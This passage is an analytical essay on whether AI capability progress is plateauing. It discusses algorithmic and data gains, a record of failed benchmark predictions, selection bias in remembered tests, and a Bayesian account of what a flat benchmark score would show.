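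In a December 2026 article, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This counts against another argument for a plateau, that progress must stop when companies run short of chips and electricity. A chip shortage would still slow progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

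"Algorithms" can include better training text as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. The result gives reason to doubt that models stop improving when their designs do, but it isn't evidence about abstract reasoning.

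### How often tests have held out

A forecaster can also check how similar past claims turned out. The useful ones include a date and something that AI was not expected to do.

| Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | Chatbots answered such questions little more than a year later |
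| March 2024 | Lott: no perfect Mensa Norway score for another four to ten years | Two models had one after two and a half years |
| November 2024 | Terence Tao, mathematician: FrontierMath's hardest problems will resist AI for at least several years | Epoch AI declared a harder tier saturated after 22 months |
| December 2024 | ARC Prize: o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | It scored 3% |
| January 2026 | Chollet and colleagues: doing well on the first two ARC-AGI tests efficiently needs new ideas | Four offline entries passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within the year |
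| December 2026 | Fortnow: AI won't settle P versus NP soon | Still open |

Four of the six claims failed. The ARC Prize claim held, but only for the model it named, and Fortnow's claim is too recent to be much evidence. With only six cases, the record is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

Forecasts can also predict progress that is too fast. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, the leading models scored under 10%. Its developers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and the exam became a legacy test only later.

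People are also more likely to remember the tests that models mastered. Suppose models master 40 out of 100 hard tests within two years. If people remember 90% of those 40 and 20% of the other 60, they will recall 36 tests that models mastered and 12 that they didn't, and conclude that models master 75% of hard tests within two years when the true share is 40%. Companies make this worse because they have little reason to advertise a test on which their new model hasn't improved, and other researchers then stop running it.

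A fairer base rate would start from a list made in advance. For example, a researcher could list every benchmark in Epoch AI's database whose best score was under 20% in January 2025, then look up all of them two years later, including those nobody talks about any more.

Clear cases of a flat score are hard to find among well-known tests, perhaps partly because of this selection. The best current candidates are tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, these low scores come from a single date, and showing that a score is flat requires results from at least two.

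### What would count as evidence for a limit

How much a flat stretch should change anyone's mind depends on how often scores go flat for other reasons. Suppose someone puts the chance of a limit at 10% before seeing the scores. A limit would certainly produce a flat year. If a share f of tests without a limit also have a flat year, the new probability is

P(limit) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f)

If f is 30%, the probability rises only to 27%. If the tester can rule out enough other explanations to bring f down to 5%, the probability rises to 69%. Ruling out other explanations therefore helps much more than waiting another year on the same test with the same kind of model.

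To suggest a lasting plateau, scores would have to stay flat for several developers, since one company can lose two years to its own mistakes. They would also have to stay flat across methods, including larger base models, more reinforcement learning, training during the test and systems that write their own programs. Neither ten times as much test-time compute nor a harness that preserves the model's memory should raise them. The test must still have valid questions that people can answer and the models can't, and its scoring formula must register small improvements.

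None of the earlier flat stretches met all of these conditions.

| Flat stretch | Condition it didn't meet |
|---|---|
| Mensa Norway, March to September 2024 | Nobody had yet released a reasoning model |
| ARC-AGI-1 with base models, 2020 to 2024 | Program search and test-time training did much better |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic's loss kept falling |
| ARC-AGI-3 below 1%, spring 2026 | The harness deleted the models' reasoning, and the formula hid early gains |

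This record supports the conditions less than it seems to, because it is easy to choose conditions that fit cases whose outcomes are already known. In early 2024, few people could have named the missing method. Testers can only try methods that exist, so even a score that passes every check is evidence about current methods, not about everything a transformer could do.

The test must also be large enough to show a gain. If a model scores 40% on a 120-task set like those in ARC-AGI-2, its successor must score about 12 percentage points higher on another such set before chance is an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their answers task by task would reveal smaller gains.

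METR could apply these checks to its evaluation-design task now. The task leaves plenty of room for higher scores. METR could repeat it with the next models from several companies, giving them more time, better tools and examples of evaluations that its staff found useful. If the models still produced nothing useful after a year or two, that would be serious evidence of a limit on research judgement, even if models kept improving at matrix puzzles.
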